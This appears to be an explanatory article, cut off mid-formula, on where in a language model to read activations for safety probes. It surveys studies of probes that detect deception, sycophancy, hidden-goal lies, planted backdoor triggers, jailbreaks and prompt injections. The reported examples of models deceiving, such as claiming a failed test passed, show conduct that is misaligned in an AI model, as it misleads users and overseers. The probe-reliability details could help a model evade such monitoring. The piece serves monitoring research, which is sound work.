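# Where to read a language model's activations for safety probes: layers and token positions

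## What a probe reads and what has to be chosen

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a running language model and turns them into a score for some property that matters for safety, such as deception or a request for help with a crime. The model computes those numbers anyway to write its reply, so a probe needs little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes were about as accurate as a separate medium-sized language model that reads the conversation as text, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Whoever builds a probe must first choose which of the model's many internal numbers to give it, a choice that doesn't arise with a text classifier.

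### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), so a 130-word paragraph is about 200 tokens.

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

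$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $f$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and layer is an activation. The activation after layer 12 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first twelve layers added. Most probes read this stream because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, it is the only channel through which the model's parts pass information across layers and positions.

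Attention in these models is causal, so the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A "Yes" after "Did you lie?" has a different activation from a "Yes" after "Would you like tea?", though the token is the same. The first words of a request have the same activations whether the request turns out to be for a cake recipe or a bomb recipe. Only the last position has access to the whole input. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how information reaches that position in a model with a planted Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Attention at layers 3 to 7 gradually gathered information from the phrase's nine tokens into the last position.

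The smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 200-token text therefore produces 32 × 200 = 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers. A simple probe reads only one of these activations. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, so the same text produces about 131 million numbers. McKenzie and colleagues read that model's activations at every token, but only at layer 31.

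Layer numbers mean little across models of different sizes, so layers are better compared by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 31 of 80 is at 39%, close to layer 12 of 32. Some authors number layers from zero, which shifts the percentage slightly.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight and adds up the results:

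$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{4096}x_{4096} + b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score $s$ increases as the activation lies further along it. If a probability-like value is needed, the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score into a number between 0 and 1.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method for networks that recognise images. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer without altering the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the layers that feed them, but they hold it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out more accurately.

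A linear probe measures the information that is easy to read at a given place, which can be less than the activations there contain. In the model with the Latin trigger, linear probes for telling French from English classified the text as English through much of the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would produce French was still present. Damaging the activation at the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

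Researchers first used probes to study networks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the later use of probes as monitors, which need weights that work on text the builder has never seen. There are two common ways to find these weights.

Logistic regression starts from labelled examples, with $y = 1$ for, say, deceptive ones and $y = 0$ for honest ones, and searches for the weights that minimise

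$$-\sum_j \big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives high probabilities to wrong answers. The last term penalises large weights. This penalty matters because 4,096 weights can separate a few hundred examples in infinitely many ways, many of which rely on chance patterns in those examples.

The difference-of-means probe needs no search for its weights, which are the average activation of one class minus the average of the other, $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. When the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of each pair share. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* and give a reason to prefer it to logistic regression. Suppose truth has one direction in the activations and an unrelated feature has another, not quite at right angles to it. Logistic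 regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature because that separates the training examples by a wider margin, so the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. The tilt does help on new data of the same kind as the training data, so for that case Marks and Tegmark restore it by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

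Neither method is best for every task. Marks and Tegmark found the two about equally accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared them in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high-stakes conversations, while difference of means gave the best detector of sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim.

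### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

A probe's score raises an alarm only if it reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that reach the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful examples that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a common procedure, which is to score a set of harmless prompts, set the threshold so that 1% of them reach it, and then keep it fixed.

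If one request in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 requests contain 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A probe with a 1% false positive rate would flag 999 of the harmless requests. Even if it caught every harmful request, it would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

Most papers report AUROC instead, which involves no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

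$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

If a probe gives two harmful examples scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful example scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, cites this as an advantage when comparing models.

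The trouble is that AUROC averages over all pairs, while a 1% false positive rate depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. Imagine 1,000 harmless prompts, of which 980 score below every harmful prompt and 20 score above every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.98. Yet a threshold that lets through at most 10 false alarms must sit above every harmful prompt, and the probe catches nothing. Prompts of that awkward sort do exist. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues built rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its verdict once they deleted the word "emergency". Their probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike the training data, and the best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. (The best language-model monitor in the comparison managed 55%.)

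Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the same gap in other settings. On the high-stakes data, a monitor that combined activations with word statistics reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases under a 5% false-alarm limit. This was partly because Gao had only 69 harmless examples for setting the threshold and so placed it high; under 1% of harmless test cases crossed it. In a second test, agents read a tool result containing hidden hostile instructions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

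That last comparison mixes two units. The AUROC measured performance on single attempts, whereas the alarm covered cases of ten attempts and went off if any one of them scored high. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, then $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of harmless cases will raise at least one. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token, per reply or per conversation. By Gao's formula, a builder also needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms under 5%, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%.

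Thresholds also become outdated when the model changes. Shire and Kim kept probes and thresholds fixed while updating the underlying model. In the worst of their 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. An update that raises every score by the same amount preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but still pushes harmless prompts above the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the false positive rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase, without new labels.

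### The detection mask

Most texts contain tokens that a probe should not read. Bajwa and Poesio call the set of tokens that a probe may read the detection mask. In their deception data, each training pair consists of two conversations. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) tells the model that it is an honest assistant in one and a deceptive one in the other. Both continue with the same request for a fact and the same unfinished reply, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". A probe that could read the system prompt would separate the two perfectly by recognising the word "deceptive", but it would be useless on real conversations, which don't contain such a label. The mask therefore includes only the unfinished reply, which is 7 of the 56 tokens.

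Masking the word does not remove its influence, because attention carries earlier text forward into the reply's activations. The probe is meant to pick up this influence, but it is unclear whether it has learned to recognise an intention to deceive or the after-effect of an instruction to deceive. Four of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on a test set where, again, only the system prompt differed and the answers were identical. On role-play scenarios where the answers differed, the best probe reached 0.706. The model's small size may be part of the reason, since earlier work with a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios.

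Other behaviours need other masks. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio kept only the reply, because a probe that read the user's claim could learn to detect false claims instead. For high-stakes conversations, they kept every speaker's words but dropped the chat-template tokens, the fixed markers around each turn. These template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, were identical in both classes and diluted the average. Dropping them is not a general rule, though, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reads the template tokens that follow the prompt to predict whether the model is about to answer correctly.

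### What the probe should detect

The right mask depends on the target, and "deception" or "harm" can each refer to several targets. A harmful request is complete when the user's turn ends, so the evidence is available before the model responds. High stakes are a property of the situation, and any speaker can introduce them at any point. McKenzie and colleagues argue that judging them often requires every token of the conversation.

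Choosing where to read intent is harder, since intent has to be present before the act. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train on the same kind of paired prompts as Bajwa and Poesio but leave out the last five tokens of each reply. The text then stops at "The blue whale is the...", before it is true or false, so the probe has to rely on what the system prompt set up. In longer tasks the signal can appear much earlier. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses an agent's activations in the steps before the decisive one to predict whether it will end up deceiving, and the AUROC is still 0.904 when the seven latest of those steps are left out. Accuracy that early may reflect a plan, or only circumstances in which deception is likely.

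A statement can't be judged true or false until it ends. "The city of Chicago is in" could become either, depending on the words that follow, so Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the closing punctuation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, which read different positions. Some read the last token of a statement, some read the reply without its final five tokens, and some read the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied.

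Saying something false also differs from lying, because a speaker can be sincerely wrong. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Often the conversation contains the proof, for instance when a tool reports a failed test and the model then tells the user that it passed, so a good enough reader of the text could catch the falsehood as well as a probe could. Gao argues formally that, for a given model, an activation is a fixed function of the text, so it cannot add information to the full text but can make some of it easier to extract.

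Other falsehoods can't be identified from the conversation alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny the same goal, so only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe on the activations still distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

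## How detection accuracy changes from layer to layer

Once builders have decided what a probe should detect and which tokens it may read, they can choose its layer by experiment. They usually run a layer sweep, in which they train the same kind of probe on every layer and compare the scores. In most sweeps for safety properties, the best layer is between a third and four-fifths of the way through the model. The AUROC at that layer is between 0 and about 0.08 higher than at the last layer.

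### Running a layer sweep

A sweep takes little compute because one pass of a text through the model produces the activations of every layer. The builder runs each labelled example through the model once, reduces the activations in the detection mask to one vector per layer (for example, by averaging them or keeping only the last token's), and stores the vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per example, or about 260 megabytes for a thousand examples at two bytes per number. The remaining steps use only the stored vectors.

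The builder then trains one probe per layer. Training scores are useless for comparing them, since a probe with so many weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly at any layer. Cross-validation gets round this. In the five-fold version, the builder splits the examples into five parts, trains on four of them, scores the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test. Both members of a matched pair go into the same part, so that no probe faces a text whose near-copy it has already seen. The score of layer $l$ is the average over the five rounds, and the sweep picks the layer with the highest average:

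$$\bar{A}(l) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \text{AUROC}_k(l), \qquad l^* = \arg\max_l \bar{A}(l)$$

Plotting $\bar{A}(l)$ against relative depth lets a builder compare the curves of different models. Some builders use a single validation set instead of five folds. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained on 500 prompts and validated on 100. On a toxicity dataset, they took 222 seconds to choose a layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

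### Simple and complex behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio tested difference-of-means probes, which are quick to compute, on averaged activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of their three behaviours, they chose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, taking the earliest if layers tied. They built the deception pairs from 306 facts, and the two examples in each pair differ only in the system prompt. In the sycophancy data, a self-described geography professor might tell the assistant that Bishkek is in Germany and ask for its view, and the assistant either agrees or says it is in Kyrgyzstan. The examples within each high-stakes pair are less alike. In one pair, the first user wants help designing a park and the second wants help assessing the risk that a dam will fail.

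The AUROC for detecting deception peaked at 1.000 at layer 12 (37.5% of the model's depth) and was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. The AUROC for sycophancy peaked at 0.940 at layer 19 (59%), and for high-stakes situations at 0.949 at layer 20 (62.5%).

Bajwa and Poesio's explanation is that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Their deception probe only needs to detect one contrast in the assistant's persona, and a typical example gives it six tokens to read. The sycophancy probe has to combine the reply's stance with the truth of the user's claim, because in 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples the assistant also agrees with a user who is right. High-stakes examples describe whole situations and have a median length of 58 tokens. Marks and Tegmark had earlier seen a similar pattern, with truth becoming linearly readable in later layers for structurally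 more complex statements.

This account is plausible, but it rests on three behaviours in one model, and it is easy to find a ranking of complexity that fits three results. The deception curve is also so flat that a probe at layer 19 or 20 would have worked almost as well as one at layer 12. The sweep therefore shows that deception becomes readable earlier than the other two behaviours, but not that builders must read it earlier. Model size may matter too, since McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 (39%) for high-stakes situations in a larger Llama, with training data from the same source. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model may represent the stakes earlier, though the two sweeps also used different probes and scores.

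In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements were true and told them to answer honestly, neutrally or deceptively. The deceptive instruction worked, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% under the honest instruction to 10%. Probes on the last token before the answer best predicted the model's "True" or "False" near layer 14 in Llama, a little under halfway through, and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, about halfway. On statements joined by "and" or "or" and on less tidy factual claims, Llama's peak shifted to layer 16. This gives some support to the complexity account, which predicts a shift in that direction, although two layers is a small shift.

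Those probes predict an answer, which is different from detecting deception. Long and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find where the deceptive instruction itself changes the activations. This tool rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They averaged the features under each instruction and compared the averages layer by layer. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 and were farthest apart at layer 16. The honest and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

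The divergence occurs in the same region as Bajwa and Poesio's layer 12. As in their experiment, part of it may come from the prompt's wording, which here tells the model to assess the statement "incorrectly".

Accuracy at detecting deception can peak in later layers on other datasets. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They then trained probes on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in the models under 3 billion parameters and about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones. Recognizing that a fluent argument supports a wrong answer takes knowledge of the subject,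 so the later peak fits the complexity account. A good layer for detecting "deception" in one dataset may therefore be a poor one in another.

A high probe score at a layer does not mean that the model relies on that layer for the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio tested this by steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. They measured how far this moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. For deception, the five-layer block with the largest effect was layers 11 to 15, which includes the best layer for detection. For sycophancy and high stakes, it was layers 6 to 10, well before the detection peaks at layers 19 and 20. Altering a behaviour therefore requires a separate sweep over layers from detecting it.

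### Harm in the records of AI agents

All these texts are short. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, worked with trajectories, the full records of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. They pooled 9,487 trajectories (42% unsafe) from six benchmarks and gave them to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. Qwen3-4B only read the trajectories, many of which came from other agents, including GPT-4o.

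They scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the probe catches). On validation data, macro-F1 rose through the early layers, reached 80.9 at layer 22 (61% depth) and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. The 95% confidence interval on the chosen probe's test score was plus or minus 1.9 points, a margin equal to that drop. But they scored both layers on the same trajectories, so the difference between the layers is more certain than the interval suggests.

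Whatever the size of the gap, reading at layer 22 can save computation. If a copy of the model runs only to feed the probe, its operator can delete the 14 layers above, which cuts computation by about 39%. This isn't possible when the probe monitors the model that is writing the reply, because that model has to run all its layers.

Jiao and Anderson also built a more controlled test from 180 pairs of trajectories. The trajectories in each pair have identical messages and final actions, and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. In one pair, an agent passes a user's password to a login tool. The safe version labels the tool's two inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and explains neither. A difference-of-means probe on the last token ranked the unsafe version higher in up to 98% of pairs in general-purpose models. When Jiao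 and Anderson instead spoiled the description of a tool that the agent never used, the probe ranked the altered version higher in 54% of pairs for Qwen3-4B, so it was reacting to more than a missing description.

The signal in these pairs was strongest in the intermediate layers and weakened towards the last one. Three guard models (language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe) did no better than chance on the same pairs, even though probes on their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The weaker signal at the last layer may explain only part of that failure. A guard's label depends on the last layer's activations along a fixed direction, and in all three guards this direction was nearly unrelated to the one that separates safe from unsafe tool use.

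### Flat curves and late peaks

The best layer for detection depends on the task, even within one model, and is not always in the middle. Ermellino and colleagues tested probes across the layers of four small language models on several tasks. On social-media prompts, Llama-3.2-3B reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layers 13 and 14 of 28 and ended at 0.89. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, fell from 0.88 at layer 14 of 22 to 0.83 at the end. On prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, scores did not decline in the later layers. Llama-3.2-1B reached its highest score, 0.94, in its last three layers, and Qwen2-1.5B in its last five. Both models had peaked near the middle on the social-media prompts.

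On easy tasks, accuracy barely changes from layer to layer. On prompts about human resources, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.98 or 0.99 at every layer from the eighth onwards. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports an extreme case in Llama-3-8B, using 300 harmful requests from one public dataset and 300 everyday instructions from another. Probes classified about 99.7% of them correctly at early, middle and final layers, so results on such data can't be used to rank the layers. The probes may not have been detecting harm, because each class came from its own dataset and a probe could use differences in topic or phrasing.

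Anthropic found that probes on late layers worked well on a harder task. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to detect jailbreaks with little computation. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, here to obtain information about biological weapons. They report that in early experiments the quality of linear probes "remained consistently high right up until the final layer". This led them to convert the model into a classifier by retraining only its last layers. Retraining a single layer brought it close to a classifier with every layer retrained, and retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The activations that enter the last layer must therefore hold most of what this task needs, in a form that one more layer can use. Probe quality could still have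 peaked modestly at an earlier layer.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion for harmful replies, using a small classifier that reads the internal states of a frozen language model. The classifier's AUROC was 0.965 with only the final layer and no higher than 0.968 with up to eight layers. The gain was larger for hallucinations (invented facts that a model states as true), where AUROC rose from 0.775 with one layer to 0.799 with eight. These comparisons add layers to the final one instead of replacing it, so they don't directly test a middle layer by itself. They do suggest that a middle layer would have only a small advantage over the final layer on harmful replies.

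*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) also reports that accuracy rose steadily with depth in GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, approaching 90% in the last layers of GPT-2 medium. The probes classified prompts as being about sentiment, arithmetic or factual questions. This is weak evidence about safety probes because the task is unrelated to safety, and the same paper elsewhere gives an average of 73% for probes on the final layer of GPT-2 medium. The prompt-injection curves are a better reason to include the last layers in a sweep.

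### How large the advantage is

Model size accounts for some of the disagreement. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built datasets from minimal pairs, in which the two texts differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a request for a printer that makes passable "twenty pound notes at home" becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces "twenty pound". A probe can't succeed on such pairs by relying on topic or style. In seven Qwen2.5 models, the best layer for a last-token probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Its lead over the last layer shrank from 0.084 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.018 in the 72-billion-parameter model.

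| Study | Model | Task | Depth of best layer | Lead over last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wei | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Minimal pairs | 64–80% (range over seven sizes) | 0.084 AUROC |
| Wu and Wei | Qwen2.5-72B | Minimal pairs | 64–80% (range over seven sizes) | 0.018 AUROC |
| Ermellino and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B | Unsafe social-media prompts | 64% | 0.05 AUROC |
| Ermellino and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Unsafe social-media prompts | 46–50% | 0.03 AUROC |
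| Ermellino and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B | Prompt injection | 86–100% | None |
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Unsafe agent trajectories | 61% | 1.9 points of macro-F1 |
| *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* | Llama-3-8B | Harmful or everyday requests | No clear peak | None |

Macro-F1 and AUROC measure different things, so only rows that use the same metric are comparable. Within the AUROC rows, the lead is largest in the smallest model and on tasks where single words don't reveal the answer. The trend with model size would also help to reconcile Anthropic's remark with the other results, since Cunningham and colleagues probed a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, while most of the others used models with a few billion parameters.

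A lead of 0.018 matters in a large model, where probes already make few errors. When Wu and Wei trained a more elaborate probe on the 72-billion-parameter model with a million labels, its AUROC on true and false statements was 0.944, which is 0.056 short of perfect. A change of 0.018 would be about a third of that gap.

Inside the peak region, the exact layer matters much less. Ermellino and colleagues treat all layers within 0.015 of the highest AUROC as one plateau, and count any of them as a good choice. By this standard, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe had at least ten good layers, and the difference between layers 12 and 13 doesn't matter. The highest score among dozens of layers also tends to overstate how well that layer will do on new data.

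### Which vector to read within a layer

These sweeps treat a layer as if it offered one vector, usually the residual stream after the layer has added its output. In fact a layer computes several vectors on the way, because it rescales the stream to a standard size before the attention part and again before the feed-forward part. With $a^l$ again standing for the attention output, the second half of the layer works like this:

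$$z^l = h^{l-1} + a^l, \qquad n^l = g \odot \frac{z^l}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big((z^l)^2\big)}}, \qquad h^l = z^l + f^l(n^l)$$

Here $n^l$ is the normalised input to the feed-forward part, and $g$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the vector. Llama models normalise this way, but also add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The feed-forward part $f^l$ has an intermediate vector, the feed-forward activation, which is generally longer than the residual stream. A probe can read any of these vectors.

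In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight such vectors at each layer, in more than 144,000 evaluations of image and language models. They tested nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. Each probe was a logistic regression on vectors averaged over the text's tokens. The baseline was the residual stream at the last layer.

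The best combination of layer and vector was 2.0 to 4.1 percentage points more accurate than that baseline, depending on the model. Choosing the best layer but still reading the residual stream achieved only 39% of this gain on average. The best combination used the normalised input $n^l$ in eight of the nine models and never used the residual stream at the end of a layer.

Odonnat and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed location for language models, the normalised input at 60% depth, which is the nineteenth layer of a 32-layer model. This location gave 86% of the possible gain without any search. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 57.6% at the baseline, 58.3% for the residual stream at 60% depth, 61.1% for the normalised input at the same depth and 61.6% at the best location. Across the nine models, moving to 60% depth but still reading the residual stream added only half a point on average, and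 it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama. Reading the normalised input at that depth added 2.4 points on average and raised accuracy in every model.

Averaging over tokens may explain part of the difference. In a plain average of residual-stream vectors, a few tokens with very large values can dominate the result. Normalisation puts all tokens on a similar scale before averaging. If this is the main reason for the difference, normalisation should help less for probes that read a single token.

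Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% location after seeing results on the same tasks they used to evaluate it, so its margin may be smaller on new tasks. Those tasks were general text classification and did not include detecting deception or harm. For image models, the best fixed choice was instead the feedforward activation of the final layer. The normalised input is still easy to add to a sweep for a safety probe. It needs no extra passes through the model, though storing it alongside the residual stream doubles the space, since both have the same number of values.

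## Why middle layers often work best

It is not obvious why a probe's accuracy should peak partway through a model. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before and from nothing else, so later layers have no new source of information about the text. Let $H^l$ be the activations of all tokens after layer $l$, and $Y$ the property that the probe should detect. Then

$$I(Y; H^{l}) \le I(Y; H^{l-1}) \le \dots \le I(Y; H^{0})$$

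where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The vectors in $H^0$ are the tokens' starting vectors, so they are just the text in another notation. A classifier that could make perfect use of every activation would never do better at layer 16 than at layer 0.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so its performance depends on how the information is encoded. Many probes also read only one token. A layer as a whole can't contain more information than the layer before it, but a single token can gain information from layer to layer because attention copies it from earlier tokens. Later positions benefit because they have more earlier tokens to draw on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a truth probe was tested on models playing characters who state falsehoods. It scored 0.63, close to chance, when it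 read the last token of each statement, and 0.90 when it read the marker that closes the turn.

Both limits help to explain why accuracy rises with depth. It is harder to explain why it later falls.

### A property that no weighted sum can read

Suppose a user makes a claim, the model agrees or disagrees, and the activation contains two numbers. The first, $a$, is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it disagrees. The second, $c$, is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reply is correct when $a$ equals $c$.

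| Agrees ($a$) | Claim is true ($c$) | Reply | $1 - a - c + 2ac$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Correct | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Correct | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Incorrect | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Incorrect | 0 |

A linear probe computes $s = w_a a + w_c c + b$. To work, it must score both correct cases higher than both incorrect ones. But the scores of the two correct cases add up to $w_a + w_c + 2b$, and so do the scores of the two incorrect cases. Because the sums are equal, no choice of weights can meet this requirement.

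The activation already contains $a$ and $c$, which together determine whether the reply is correct. A later layer can make this information readable by computing the product $ac$. A feed-forward unit can do this by outputting $a + c - 1$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the product is in the activation, a weighted sum of $a$, $c$ and $ac$ gives the last column of the table, which separates the cases perfectly.

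Sycophantic agreement is easier for a linear probe to detect than correctness. It is the case where $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, and $a - c$ is higher there than in the other three cases, so a probe can detect it as soon as both numbers are readable at the token it reads.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found a similar pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The users in their prompts made claims such as "18 - 12 = 5", and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer. They built difference-of-means probes for sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a false claim) and genuine agreement (agreeing with a true one). At layers 5 to 15 the AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.8, because the probes mostly distinguished agreement from disagreement. In terms of the example, the probes could read $a$ but not $c$. At layers 20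 to 30 the AUROC exceeded 0.97.

Across nine datasets, the probes' main directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25, about halfway through the model, the similarity was 0.07. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Probes could detect flattery such as "You are brilliant" by layer 8, presumably because it can be recognized from the words of the reply without checking any facts.

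### Early layers and the meaning of words

Early layers can't make such comparisons because the model must first work out what the words mean. Tokenizers often split words into pieces that lack the meaning of the whole, such as "Libert" and "arian" for "Libertarian". *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that models process text in four overlapping stages. The first joins tokens into words and names, the second builds up features of the text, the third turns these features into candidates for the next token, and the last sharpens the choice among the candidates.

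The evidence comes from experiments that deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models while the models read ordinary text. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy across these interventions. Attention in the early layers also went disproportionately to the previous five tokens, as expected if those layers assemble words from neighbouring pieces.

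Joining word pieces finishes too early to fully explain why middle layers often work best. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama2-7B by copying activations between matched runs. They located it at layer 1, where attention carries a signal from a word's earlier pieces to its last one and the feed-forward part combines the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the best layers for detecting deception, sycophancy and high stakes were 12, 19 and 20. Most of the rise in accuracy must therefore come from relations between words and sentences, such as whether a reply matches a claim and whether the claim is true. Lad and colleagues' second stage covers this processing, and they cite earlier studies in which probing accuracy rises steeply over the same layers.

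### Late layers and the next token

A language model's final layer produces a score for every possible next token, so its activations may mainly represent what comes next and hold less information about the text so far. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the last layer can become too specialised to the model's training task.

Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to examine when this change begins. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The result barely approached the final prediction until about halfway through the model, then moved towards it. The late layers also contained more neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, and the feed-forward parts added their largest vectors to the residual stream near the end.

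Large additions can hurt a probe without erasing anything. Suppose the probe's scores for harmful and harmless texts each follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and that the centres of the curves are $\delta$ apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

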